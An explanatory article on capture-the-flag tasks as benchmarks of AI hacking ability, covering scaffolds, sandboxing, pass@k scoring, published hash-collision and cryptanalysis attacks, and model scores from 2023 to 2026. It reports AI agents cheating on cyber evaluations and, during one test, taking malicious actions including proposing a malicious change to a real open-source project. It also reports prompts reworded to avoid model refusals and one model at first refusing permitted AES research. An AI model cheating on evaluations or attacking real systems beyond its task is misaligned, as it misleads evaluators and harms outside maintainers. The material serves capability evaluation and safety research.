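# Capture-the-flag tasks as tests of AI offensive cyber capability

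## What a capture-the-flag task is and how an AI agent is tested on one

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle whose answer is a short secret string, called the flag. The puzzle's author builds a program, file or network service with a deliberate weakness and places the flag where a solver should be able to read it only by exploiting that weakness. Submitting the correct flag solves the task. Hackers and students have competed at these puzzles since the 1990s. Since about 2023, AI companies, university researchers and government institutes have also given them to language models to test how well the models can hack.

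### The contest

Capture-the-flag contests take their name from the outdoor game. The DEF CON security conference has hosted a well-known one since 1996, according to *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most contests now follow the "jeopardy" format, in which organisers publish a set of independent puzzles, teams solve them in roughly any order, and each flag earns points. In the less common attack-defence format, teams break into each other's machines while protecting their own. AI evaluators mostly use tasks that come from jeopardy contests or imitate them.

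Janse van Rensburg and Baker describe the usual categories roughly as follows.

| Category | What the solver gets | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography ("crypto") | An encrypted message, or a service that uses encryption badly | Break the message, or make the service leak its keys |
| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | A connection to a running program, and in easier puzzles a copy of the program or its source code | Make the program misbehave until it gives up the flag |
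| Reverse engineering ("rev") | A compiled program to download | Work out what the program does and extract the flag |
| Web | A website, often with a database behind it | Exploit a flaw in the site's pages |
| Forensics | A corrupted file, an obscure disk format or a recording of network traffic | Identify the format and recover the hidden data |

A "miscellaneous" category covers the remaining tasks, such as a maze the solver must get through by reading the source code of the program that generated it.

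Contests exist for every skill level. Carnegie Mellon University runs PicoCTF for high-school students, and students at New York University run CSAW for university teams. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) used harder, professional-level contests to build a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The largest of these contests, a 2024 event by the company Hack The Box, drew 4,493 teams by their count.

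### Why evaluators took the format over

Organisers of a contest with thousands of teams cannot read every solution, so they check the flag each team submits instead. They usually announce the flag's format in advance, often the contest's name followed by some text in curly brackets, so that players recognise a flag when they see one and a computer can do the marking. Automatic marking also suits AI testing, because an evaluator may run the same model hundreds of times and would otherwise have to judge whether each long record of commands amounts to a successful attack.

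Checking for a matching string doesn't show how the agent got the flag. Some contests use a joke or a phrase as the flag, and a player who has half of it can sometimes guess the rest. Cheating is a more serious problem than guessing. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

CTF tasks are also self-contained. The vulnerable service and the agent's tools fit into a few containers (isolated environments that share one computer), so an agent can attack freely without harming a real victim, provided the evaluator seals the test off. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access in cyber tests, and on 28 July 2026 its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. CyberScoop reported that two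 models had taken 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs while trying to solve a challenge, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already had incidents of their own.

Capture-the-flag contests also supply new tasks every year, because many organisers publish their puzzles afterwards. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents as Hackers*, collected and checked 100 tasks by hand for an early AI benchmark of this kind. Cybench has 40 tasks from four contests. Contest records already include a measure of difficulty, the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. In Cybench, this time ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

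Published puzzles tend to have published solutions, which may have been in a model's training data. This problem is known as contamination. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit it by choosing recent tasks, from 2022 to 2024. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, have private tasks. AISI's suite has 95 of them in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

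### One run from start to finish

One of the Cybench tasks, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), comes from the Hong Kong contest HKCert. The target is a website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. Its source code reveals the username and password, and a programming error lets a visitor bypass the check on the one-time codes.

The agent starts with a short task description, which contains an instruction to capture the flag at a given network address and a list of its starter files. These files are a copy of the website's source code with a dummy flag inside. The real flag exists only on the task server, a separate container that runs the same site. The agent can study the site's flaws in its own copy, but it has to attack the server to get the real flag. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task to confirm that it could be solved.

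The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. In Cybench, this is a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The language model usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes a design in which the controlling software also stays outside and sends the model's commands in. Evaluators can tighten the isolation by restricting the model's tools, protecting the host computer, or cutting off the network.

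A language model on its own only produces text. The software that turns it into an agent is the scaffold, which supplies instructions, tools and memory. Cybench's scaffold works in a loop:

1. The model reads its memory and writes a response that ends in an action, normally a command.
2. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox.
3. The scaffold adds the output to the memory, and the model takes its next turn.

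On MOTP, an agent might list the files, open the source of the login page, notice the credentials and try them on the server. In these 2024 experiments, the agent's memory held only the original instructions and the last three responses and outputs. It lost anything older unless the model had carried it forward in a running log.

Such choices can raise or lower the score, and it is hard to predict which. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven solved tasks to eight, while GPT-4o dropped from seven to four. A CTF score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. It also depends on whether the model refuses the task, because a refusal counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues ran into refusals early on and changed the prompt to tell the model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge. AISI can go further, since developers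 let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

Evaluators limit the agent's loop by capping the number of steps, the time, the money or the tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write. A token budget is the limit on tokens for one attempt. Cybench allowed 15 rounds, with at most 6,000 input tokens and (for all models but one) 2,000 output tokens per round, or no more than 120,000 tokens per attempt. Current budgets are far larger. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI allowed Mythos Preview 2.5 million tokens on the two easier tiers of its suite and 50 million on the two harder ones.

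In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a study with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, which a real attacker could easily afford. A failure at a small budget may therefore mean only that the evaluator stopped the agent too soon.

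A run ends when the agent submits an answer instead of a command, or when it reaches a limit. A program then compares the answer with the flag and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Cybench also awards the point if the flag appears in a command's output, even if the agent never submits it.

### One attempt or several

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the run. AISI averages five or ten runs per task, and the share that succeed is an estimate of single-attempt success, often written pass@1. Success within k attempts, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts finds the flag. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

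pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finding the flag on each attempt. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the agent finds the flag within five attempts about 83% of the time. Within ten attempts, it does so about 97% of the time.

This works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. An agent that scores 30% on ten tasks may have a 30% chance on each, in which case five attempts should bring it to about 83%. Or it may solve the same three tasks every time and never solve the other seven, in which case five attempts leave it at 30%. The Cybench results, for models available at the time, look more like the second case. GPT-4o found 12.5% of the flags with one attempt and 17.5% with the best of three, while an equal 12.5% chance on every task would have produced about 33%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5% with three attempts.

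AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) explains that an evaluator can use a given number of tokens on one long attempt, which gives the agent room to notice and fix its mistakes, or on several short ones. Two published scores are comparable only if both the token limit and the number of attempts match. Whether a score from one long attempt or from several short ones better indicates danger depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. A failed attempt on a CTF server uses some computing time, but on a monitored network it can expose the attacker.

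### Guided and unguided scoring

A score of 0 or 1 discards a lot of information on hard tasks. An agent that finds both flaws in MOTP but fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that never opened a file. Zhang and colleagues therefore split their tasks into subtasks, each a question with a short answer. MOTP has five: which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw in the code check, two questions about that flaw, and finally the flag.

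They could then run the same task in two modes. In unguided mode, the agent gets only the task description and either captures the flag or does not. In subtask mode, the scaffold gives the agent the questions one at a time, with up to five rounds and a single answer for each. This mode produces two scores. Subtask-guided performance counts only the final question, the flag, so it can be compared directly with the unguided result. Subtask performance is the fraction of all questions the agent answered correctly. In one run on MOTP, GPT-4o missed the second question but answered the other four correctly, including the flag, so it scored 1 on subtask-guided performance and 4/5 on subtask performance.

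Which model scored highest depended on the measure. With a single attempt per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in unguided mode with 17.5% of the flags, and GPT-4o led in guided mode, also with 17.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest subtask performance, 46.8%, although it captured only 10% of the flags in either mode. These gaps are small (one task in 40 is 2.5 percentage points), but the measures capture different abilities. The questions in guided mode give the agent hints. For example, an agent asked which file contains the flaw learns that the flaw is in one of its files. Unguided scores therefore better indicate what an agent could do alone, while guided scores come closer to showing what it could do for a person who already knows where to look.

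### From flags to attacks

Evaluators ultimately want to know whether a model could attack real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, defines a "Critical" model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

Drawing such a conclusion from captured flags requires several further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTF tasks can be effective proxies for real hacking, and some of theirs do involve published flaws in real software. Janse van Rensburg and Baker find the jeopardy format more gamified and less representative of realistic security skills than the alternatives, though a good choice of puzzles helps. AISI objects that even its own expert-level tasks test specific skills in isolation,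 while a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many machines. Unlike an attacker facing a real company, a CTF player also knows from the start that a weakness exists and that somebody has placed a flag behind it.

Other evidence can fill part of the gap. Transcripts of the runs show whether an agent exploited the intended flaw or stumbled on the flag some other way. Timings and estimates from human experts indicate roughly how hard the solved tasks were. Some researchers compare AI with people directly, as Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) did when they entered GPT-5 in elite CTF competitions. Simulated networks and tests on real software most closely resemble real attacks, and evaluators have been moving towards them as the puzzles get too easy. OpenAI has retired its internal CTF evaluation because its models scored too high for the results to tell them apart. For *Assessing GPT-6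 Astra*, Irregular ran its "atomic" challenges alongside a suite of 226 challenges that use real systems, and the model solved 86 of the 226.

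## Why hash-collision and exploitation tasks turn on known attacks

A CTF author has to know that a task can be solved, and there has to be a fair chance that some team will solve it before the contest ends. Authors therefore tend to use weaknesses that somebody has already studied. This is clearest in hash-collision tasks, because the arithmetic leaves few other ways to make them solvable.

### Hashes, collisions and preimages

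A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, such as 128 bits for MD5, 160 for SHA-1 and 256 for SHA-256 (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020, *SHA-1 is a Shambles*). The same input always gives the same output, and with a good function even a tiny change to the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Software therefore uses hashes as fingerprints. For example, a digital signature normally covers the hash of a document rather than the document itself.

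A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one for a secure function takes an impractical amount of computation. An attacker who finds one may be able to get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one. Finding a preimage, an input that produces a given hash, is harder because the attacker has to match one specific hash, while a collision can be any two inputs whose hashes match.

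Suppose a hash function has N possible outputs and behaves like a random draw from them. An attacker hashes k different inputs and looks for a match. The inputs form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of no match at all is roughly

e^(−k²/2N)

Adding up this chance for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of trials until the first match:

√(πN/2) ≈ 1.25 √N

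This is the birthday estimate. With 365 possible birthdays, it gives about 24 people, which is why two pupils in a school class often share a birthday. Finding a preimage takes about N trials on average, since each trial hits the target with probability 1/N.

| Output size | Example | Trials for a collision | Time at a billion hashes a second | Trials for a preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | MurmurHash3 (32-bit version) | 82,000 | under a thousandth of a second | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
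| 128 bits | MD5 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 730 years | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 160 bits | SHA-1 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 48 million years | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 256 bits | SHA-256 | 4.3 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10²² years | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

Ten thousand machines at this speed would find a 128-bit collision in about a month, but a 160-bit collision would take them 4,800 years. An author who wants a collision task that teams can finish in a weekend can shorten the hash output until brute force works, or write a flawed hash function for the task. A task that uses a standard function at full size is feasible only if that function has a published weakness.

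### What a published weakness is worth

MD5 and SHA-1 both have known collision attacks. Those on MD5 have been practical since 2004, according to *Another nail in the coffin for aging hashing algorithm*. For SHA-1, which was introduced in 1995, Leurent and Peyrin date the first theoretical attack to 2004 and the first real collision to 2017, when researchers ran the attack on a large cluster of graphics processors. That collision cost $110,000 in rented computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It*.

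*SHA-1 is a Shambles*, by Leurent and Peyrin, then lowered the estimated work for a collision from 3 × 10¹⁹ to about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ SHA-1 computations and put the price at about $11,000 on cheap rented processors. The birthday search would need over half a million times as many computations, which would cost about $6 billion at the same price per computation.

An ordinary collision gives the attacker little control over what the two inputs contain. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as two people's names in identity certificates, and then computes endings that make the hashes match. For SHA-1 this costs about $45,000, and Leurent and Peyrin's run took two months on 900 graphics processors. The same attack on MD5 has been practical since 2009.

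A contest team can't spend two months and $45,000 on one puzzle, but it seldom has to, because anyone can download a published colliding pair and reuse it. A task that accepts any SHA-1 collision therefore mostly tests whether the solver knows that a published one exists.

### Diffecient, a task built on a published collision

Cybench includes a similar task called Diffecient, from the 2022 SekaiCTF contest. The target is a database of security keys, and anyone who presents a valid administrator key gets the flag. A user can add one key, but the program does not accept that same key as the administrator's.

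The database uses a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records only the positions each key's hashes point to. To add a key, the program hashes it 47 times, each time with a different seed (a number that changes the function's output), and marks the 47 resulting positions out of about 4.3 billion. To check a key, it computes the 47 positions again and reports the key as present if all of them are marked. This check can wrongly report a new key as present, but the task's author kept the filter so empty that a random key has only about a one in 2⁷⁶⁸ chance of passing.

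The hash function is the 32-bit version of MurmurHash3, which programmers use for its speed and which was never designed to withstand attackers. Finding a collision under one seed takes about 82,000 trials, as the table shows. But in this task the two keys must collide under 47 seeds at once. If the 47 hashes were unrelated, that would be about as hard as finding a collision in a 1,504-bit hash.

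The cryptographers Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Daniel J. Bernstein had published pairs of inputs that hash to the same value under any seed. If a visitor adds one input from such a pair, the other maps to the same 47 positions, so the filter wrongly treats it as a stored key.

The first person to solve the task looked this up. *[SekaiCTF 2022] Diffecient* (2022) describes a search that began with the Wikipedia article on MurmurHash, moved on to a blog post about an older version of the function, and ended at an archived web page with the cryptographers' code and an example pair. The example was too short for the site's password rules, so the solver guessed at a simple way to lengthen it, which worked. The solver noted afterwards that the solution had involved no cryptanalysis and hardly any code. The task was hard in some sense, since only seven teams solved it and the fastest took more than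 seven hours, but for this solver the difficulty was finding the right page.

Zhang and colleagues allow for both cryptanalysis and known collisions in their description of the task. None of the 2024 models they tested solved it. An agent with internet access could repeat the human's search. Without access, it would have to recall a colliding pair from its training data or work one out from the structure of the hash function. Working one out takes far more skill, but either method produces the same flag.

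### Other planted flaws

Many cryptography tasks need no heavy computation at all. A stream cipher, for instance, encrypts a message M by combining it with a random-looking keystream K, using an operation called XOR (written ⊕) that cancels itself when applied twice. If a programmer uses the same keystream for two messages, the encrypted versions are M₁ ⊕ K and M₂ ⊕ K, and combining those gives

(M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

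If two messages are encrypted with the same keystream, XORing the ciphertexts cancels out the keystream. Anyone who knows one message can then read the other, however strong the cipher is. Textbooks have warned against keystream reuse for decades, and a beginners' task in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues depends on this mistake.

Exploitation tasks, in which the solver attacks a program or website, also rely on known attacks. Zhang and colleagues list the concepts behind every Cybench task, and nearly all of them are standard topics in a security course.

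| Task | Flaw the author planted |
|---|---|
| Network Tools | A buffer overflow: the program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | Unsafe loading of stored Python objects, which can carry commands |
| Frog Waf | Injection: the site treats part of a visitor's input as code |
| Glacier Exchange | Rounding errors in very large numbers |
| Back to the Past | A forgotten directory that exposes the site's old versions |
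| MOTP | A comparison that treats values of different types as equal |

Knowing the class of flaw is only part of the work, because these tasks put the flaw in a new place and surround it with new obstacles. Frog Waf has a filter that blocks most of the characters an injection attack would normally use, so the solver has to rebuild the attack from the few that remain. The fastest team took five and a half hours to solve it. Network Tools requires an overflow and then a second published technique, return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the program's own code.

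Challenge authors also have good reason to choose familiar flaws, because programmers keep introducing them. *Cryptography challenges @KalmarCTF 2026*, a zkSecurity post by the writer of several of the contest's puzzles, says these puzzles reflect mistakes common in large projects, such as accidentally leaking information and generating random numbers unsafely.

### What a solver has to do with a known attack

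A solver who relies on a known attack still has to recognise the weakness in unfamiliar code, recall or look up the technique that exploits it, adapt the technique to the task, and implement it so that it runs within the limits. Diffecient's first solver mostly had to look up the technique with a search engine and adapt it slightly. Another cryptography task can depend almost entirely on the other skills.

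Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* describes one such case, an expert-level challenge called Spell Bound. The server checks digital signatures under a scheme that Irregular invented for the challenge. It resembles ECDSA, a common signature standard, but replaces the elliptic curves of the standard with Pell curves, whose points satisfy

x² − Dy² = 1 (mod p)

for a prime p and a parameter D. The server uses four of these curves, and an agent that can forge signatures on two of them can reconstruct the flag. Irregular disguised the mathematics. The code never computes D, it writes the same operation differently each time, and its function names suggest unrelated network protocols.

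To forge a signature, the agent needed the private key, which it could get only by solving a discrete logarithm, or working out from the result alone how many times somebody applied an operation. This is very hard on a well-designed elliptic curve. On these Pell curves, however, a change of coordinates turns it into a problem in ordinary arithmetic modulo p, which a published algorithm called the number field sieve can solve much faster. The prime p has 144 bits, small enough for the sieve to finish in minutes. The agent had to solve two such problems within two minutes, using 256 megabytes of memory, so it had to do much of the work in advance.

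Earlier models failed at different points. In the runs Irregular describes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 never mentioned Pell curves or the signature algorithm. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 worked out the type of curve after many turns, but declared the discrete logarithm infeasible without trying existing software. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max usually identified the weakness, then ran out of budget while trying to install and configure the software.

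GPT-5.2 Thinking solved the challenge in about 420 turns. By turn 21 it had recognised the curve, found the change of coordinates and picked the number field sieve. The remaining turns, roughly 400, went to engineering: choosing among software packages, fixing compilation errors in code from 2017 and finding settings that were fast enough. Irregular remarks that the first phase looks harder to a human, and it had been harder for the earlier models too. Irregular's own staff also had trouble with the software when designing the solution. Irregular roughly estimates that the successful run cost less than $20.

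This is a single challenge, chosen by the company that wrote it, but a much larger set of tasks gave similar results. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 191 real cryptographic algorithms, most of them entries in competitions run by the US standards institute NIST. For 49 of these, researchers had already published a practical attack. The five main models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49. They mostly spotted the same weaknesses, and their ranking depended on which of them could turn an attack into working code. In most failures, the transcript shows that the model had found the right weakness before it ran out of time.

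The strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42 schemes with a two-hour limit and 47 with a 16-hour limit. One of the new ones was SIKE, which it broke after 8.9 hours with an attack that mathematicians had published in 2023. The benchmark's other tasks use algorithms without a known practical attack, many of them deliberately weakened. On these tasks, the longer limit turned 57 failures into successes. In roughly 49 of those cases, the weakness had already been found in the two-hour run.

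### Does a pass only show recall?

If an attack is in the literature, a model may have read it during training. A sceptic could argue that capturing a flag this way shows little beyond recall. The account of Diffecient and some results in CryptanalysisBench support this. On the old cipher FEAL-4, the Claude models named the published attack before they had read far into the source code. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced a specific published attack on the scheme RLCE-KEM in about 100 minutes, while the generally stronger Mythos 5 exceeded its two-hour limit.

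Yet models often fail even when told which attack to use, so recall alone isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Robust CBC, the hardest task in Cybench. In guided mode, the questions pointed the agent to a length-extension attack, a well-known way to forge the authentication code of a longer message, but no model carried it out. Web search also made little difference. Counting the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 17.5% of the flags without search to 20% with it, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 15%.

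Those models are old now, but Fluri and colleagues saw something similar in 2026 when they gave agents the research paper that describes the attack. The paper helped on some schemes, mainly by pointing the agent to an attack it could finish. On one scheme, pqsigrm, it hurt because the agent pursued the paper's demanding attack and missed a much less demanding one that it had found without the paper.

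Fluri and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using an attack too new to be in the training data. The attack targets the core of AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean competition, and is efficient when someone uses the same secret with many different public values. A paper described it in May 2026, and the tested models' disclosed training cutoffs were all in January 2026 or earlier. The researchers asked six models to recover the secret, and set the difficulty by limiting how many public values the agent could use, because fewer values give it fewer equations to work with.

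| Public values allowed | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (about 256) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 150 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 25 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

Four of the six models thus built a working attack that they almost certainly had not memorised, all using a more elementary method than the paper's main one. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 improved this method with a trick that does not appear in the paper, reducing the number of values needed to about 24. No model rediscovered the main method, which works with 15 values in about an hour. The results were also uneven, since the two models that succeeded with unlimited values failed with 150. Fluri and colleagues call the test suggestive rather than decisive, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that these models can only repeat what they have read.

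A pass that rests on recall can still matter for security. Real intruders rarely invent their techniques. They look for familiar mistakes that nobody has fixed, and a model that can do this for $20 a time is useful to them even if its methods are not original. Irregular points out that specialised industrial and military systems often use non-standard cryptography, where ready-made attack tools are not enough and somebody has to adapt a known method. The recall objection is stronger when the model has memorised the solution to the particular puzzle, because that solution is useless against any other target.

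### New attacks in 2026

CTF tasks depend on known attacks because of how people write the tasks. But in 2026, models produced attacks that no human had published.

Some of this work extended existing methods. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) recounts how the engineer Stephen Weis used Claude in September 2026 to adapt factoring software to graphics processors. The software then factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

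Other results exposed flaws that nobody had noticed. CryptanalysisBench includes 142 algorithms with no known attack, or none fast enough to be practical within the benchmark's limits. One is SpoC, an encryption scheme entered in a NIST competition. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a flaw in how it handles empty messages that lets an attacker recover the full secret key with only two queries. Mythos 5 also broke a scheme called KINDI, revealing an error in its published security proof. Of the 14 schemes the models broke at full strength, only these two had a flaw in the design. The models broke ten of the others through bugs in the sample code and two through gaps in the specification.

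The best-known case is HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in its mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. It cut the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The person who supervised the run was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

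Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling that AES uses with 128-bit keys. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, though still far too slow to use. At first the model wouldn't try, and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher had to tell it several times that the aim was new research. It then produced a billion tokens of output while developing the final attack. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) rates the HAWK and AES results as very different in quality.

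Progress on hash functions has been smaller. Anthropic mentions an improvement of less than a factor of ten in attacks on SHA-1, which matters little because SHA-1 was already broken. At the end of November 2026, the company also published four papers on lattice problems, the basis of new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new attack methods for a quantum computer and the other three support the security of such systems. None of this work threatens cryptography now in use.

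Measuring this kind of ability requires targets whose weaknesses nobody planted, and attacks on those targets are harder to grade. For HAWK and SpoC, a computer can run the attack and check that it recovers the key. The AES attack is too slow to run. Mythos Preview found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

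## Scores on CTF benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

Researchers have published CTF scores for successive generations of models since 2023. The early models solved only the easier tasks. By April 2026, an Anthropic model had solved every Cybench task it tried, and developers have since turned to harder tests.

### The first benchmarks

InterCode-CTF, a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, consists of 100 tasks from PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Yang's team tested ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 on it, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024).

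To build a larger set, Shao and colleagues started with 568 puzzles from CSAW, New York University's contest, and kept 200 that they had confirmed still worked. This took a lot of manual checking because old puzzles depend on outdated software and some files had gone missing. Cryptography and reverse engineering make up about half of the set.

Shao and colleagues measured difficulty by the points assigned to each task in the contest, from 1 to 500, which they call a subjective assessment. In a 50-point forensics task, the solver gets a file of seemingly random numbers that is supposed to be a QR code. In a 500-point cryptography task, the solver has to recover a secret that is the sum of three others, using only encrypted values.

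Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of Cybench tasks by first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. First-solve times predicted the 2024 results well. Without guidance, none of the eight models solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. The longest first-solve time was 136 times as long. With guiding questions, GPT-4o solved a task with a first-solve time of 52 minutes, but no model solved any other task above 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest unguided score, 17.5%, and Llama 3 70B had the lowest, 5%.

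*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) bases its tasks on real attackers' methods instead of contests. ATT&CK, a catalogue by the organisation MITRE, sorts attack techniques under 14 tactics, such as reconnaissance or stealing data, and the benchmark's 15 new tasks cover all 14. In one task, the agent scans a network for a vulnerable web service, and in another it adds its own key to a machine so that it can log in later. Four of the tasks were kept private so that models could not memorise them.

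The researchers tested 14 models in 80 combinations of model and set-up, running each combination at least ten times on each task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out reconnaissance and exploitation in several areas, while the smaller models failed most tasks. OpenAI's o1 models also did poorly, which the researchers attribute to aggressive safety filters. One task per tactic is a small sample, since the catalogue lists 637 techniques and sub-techniques. An agent that can plant a login key, for example, has shown only one of many ways to keep access to a machine.

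| Benchmark | Tasks | Origin of the tasks | Measure of difficulty | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (2023) | 100 | PicoCTF, for high-school students | Beginner level throughout | 2 |
| NYU CTF Bench (2024) | 200 | CSAW, a university contest | Points from 1 to 500 | 5 |
| Cybench (2024) | 40 | Four professional-level contests | First-solve time, 2 minutes to almost 25 hours | 8 |
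| 3CB (2024) | 15 | New, based on ATT&CK | None; at least one task per tactic | 14 |

These first results are now only of historical interest, because all the models tested and the 11-minute line are long out of date.

### From 17.5% to 100%

Progress since then is clearest on Cybench, because developers kept using it. The website AI World reports that scores rose through the 60s, 70s and 90s with successive releases of Claude Opus 4. The later figures below come from Anthropic's own tests.

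| Model | Cybench score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | One per task |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 30 per task |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 30 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 30 per task |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 10 per task |

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview result in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer releases with a new model. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, explains that the company ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, so the perfect score leaves five untested. The score is pass@1, which means the model did not need several tries at a task. Unless the five untested tasks include all those that once took the best human teams many hours, such tasks had become routine for the model.

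Anthropic had already described Cybench as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, according to AI World. OpenAI retired its internal CTF evaluation for the same reason.

The companies' late-2026 reports emphasise other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 highlights four in its summary: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OSS-Fuzz is named after a service that looks for bugs in open-source software, and Firefox 147 after a version of the web browser. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card.

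OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which involves attacks on well-protected real systems. The cybersecurity chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has one section on the evaluations that inform this judgement and another on additional assessments. A high score on capture-the-flag tasks would not be enough to determine whether a model belongs at that level.

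### AISI's four levels of difficulty

AISI has kept its CTF-style tasks in use by adding harder ones. It calls the tasks "narrow" because each tests a specific skill, such as web exploitation or reverse engineering. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) defines the four difficulty levels by who could typically solve the tasks, and gives the make-up of a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models.

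| Level | Typical solver | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI reports that models began completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and expert-level tasks in 2025. These labels are rough. In the report that gives these dates, AISI equates the apprentice level with less than one year of experience, while the July 2026 definition starts at one year. Years of experience are also a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, because solving a hard puzzle can depend on finding the right web page, as the Diffecient task showed, and a beginner may happen to find it when an expert doesn't.

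In spring 2026, scores on the expert level were still below 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to the news item *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*. This difference is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better model. AISI's full suite had about 96 tasks, 26 more than the subset, so it can contain at most 34 expert tasks even if all the extra ones are at that level. Each expert task is therefore worth at least 2.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.8-point gap between the models.

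### Open and closed models

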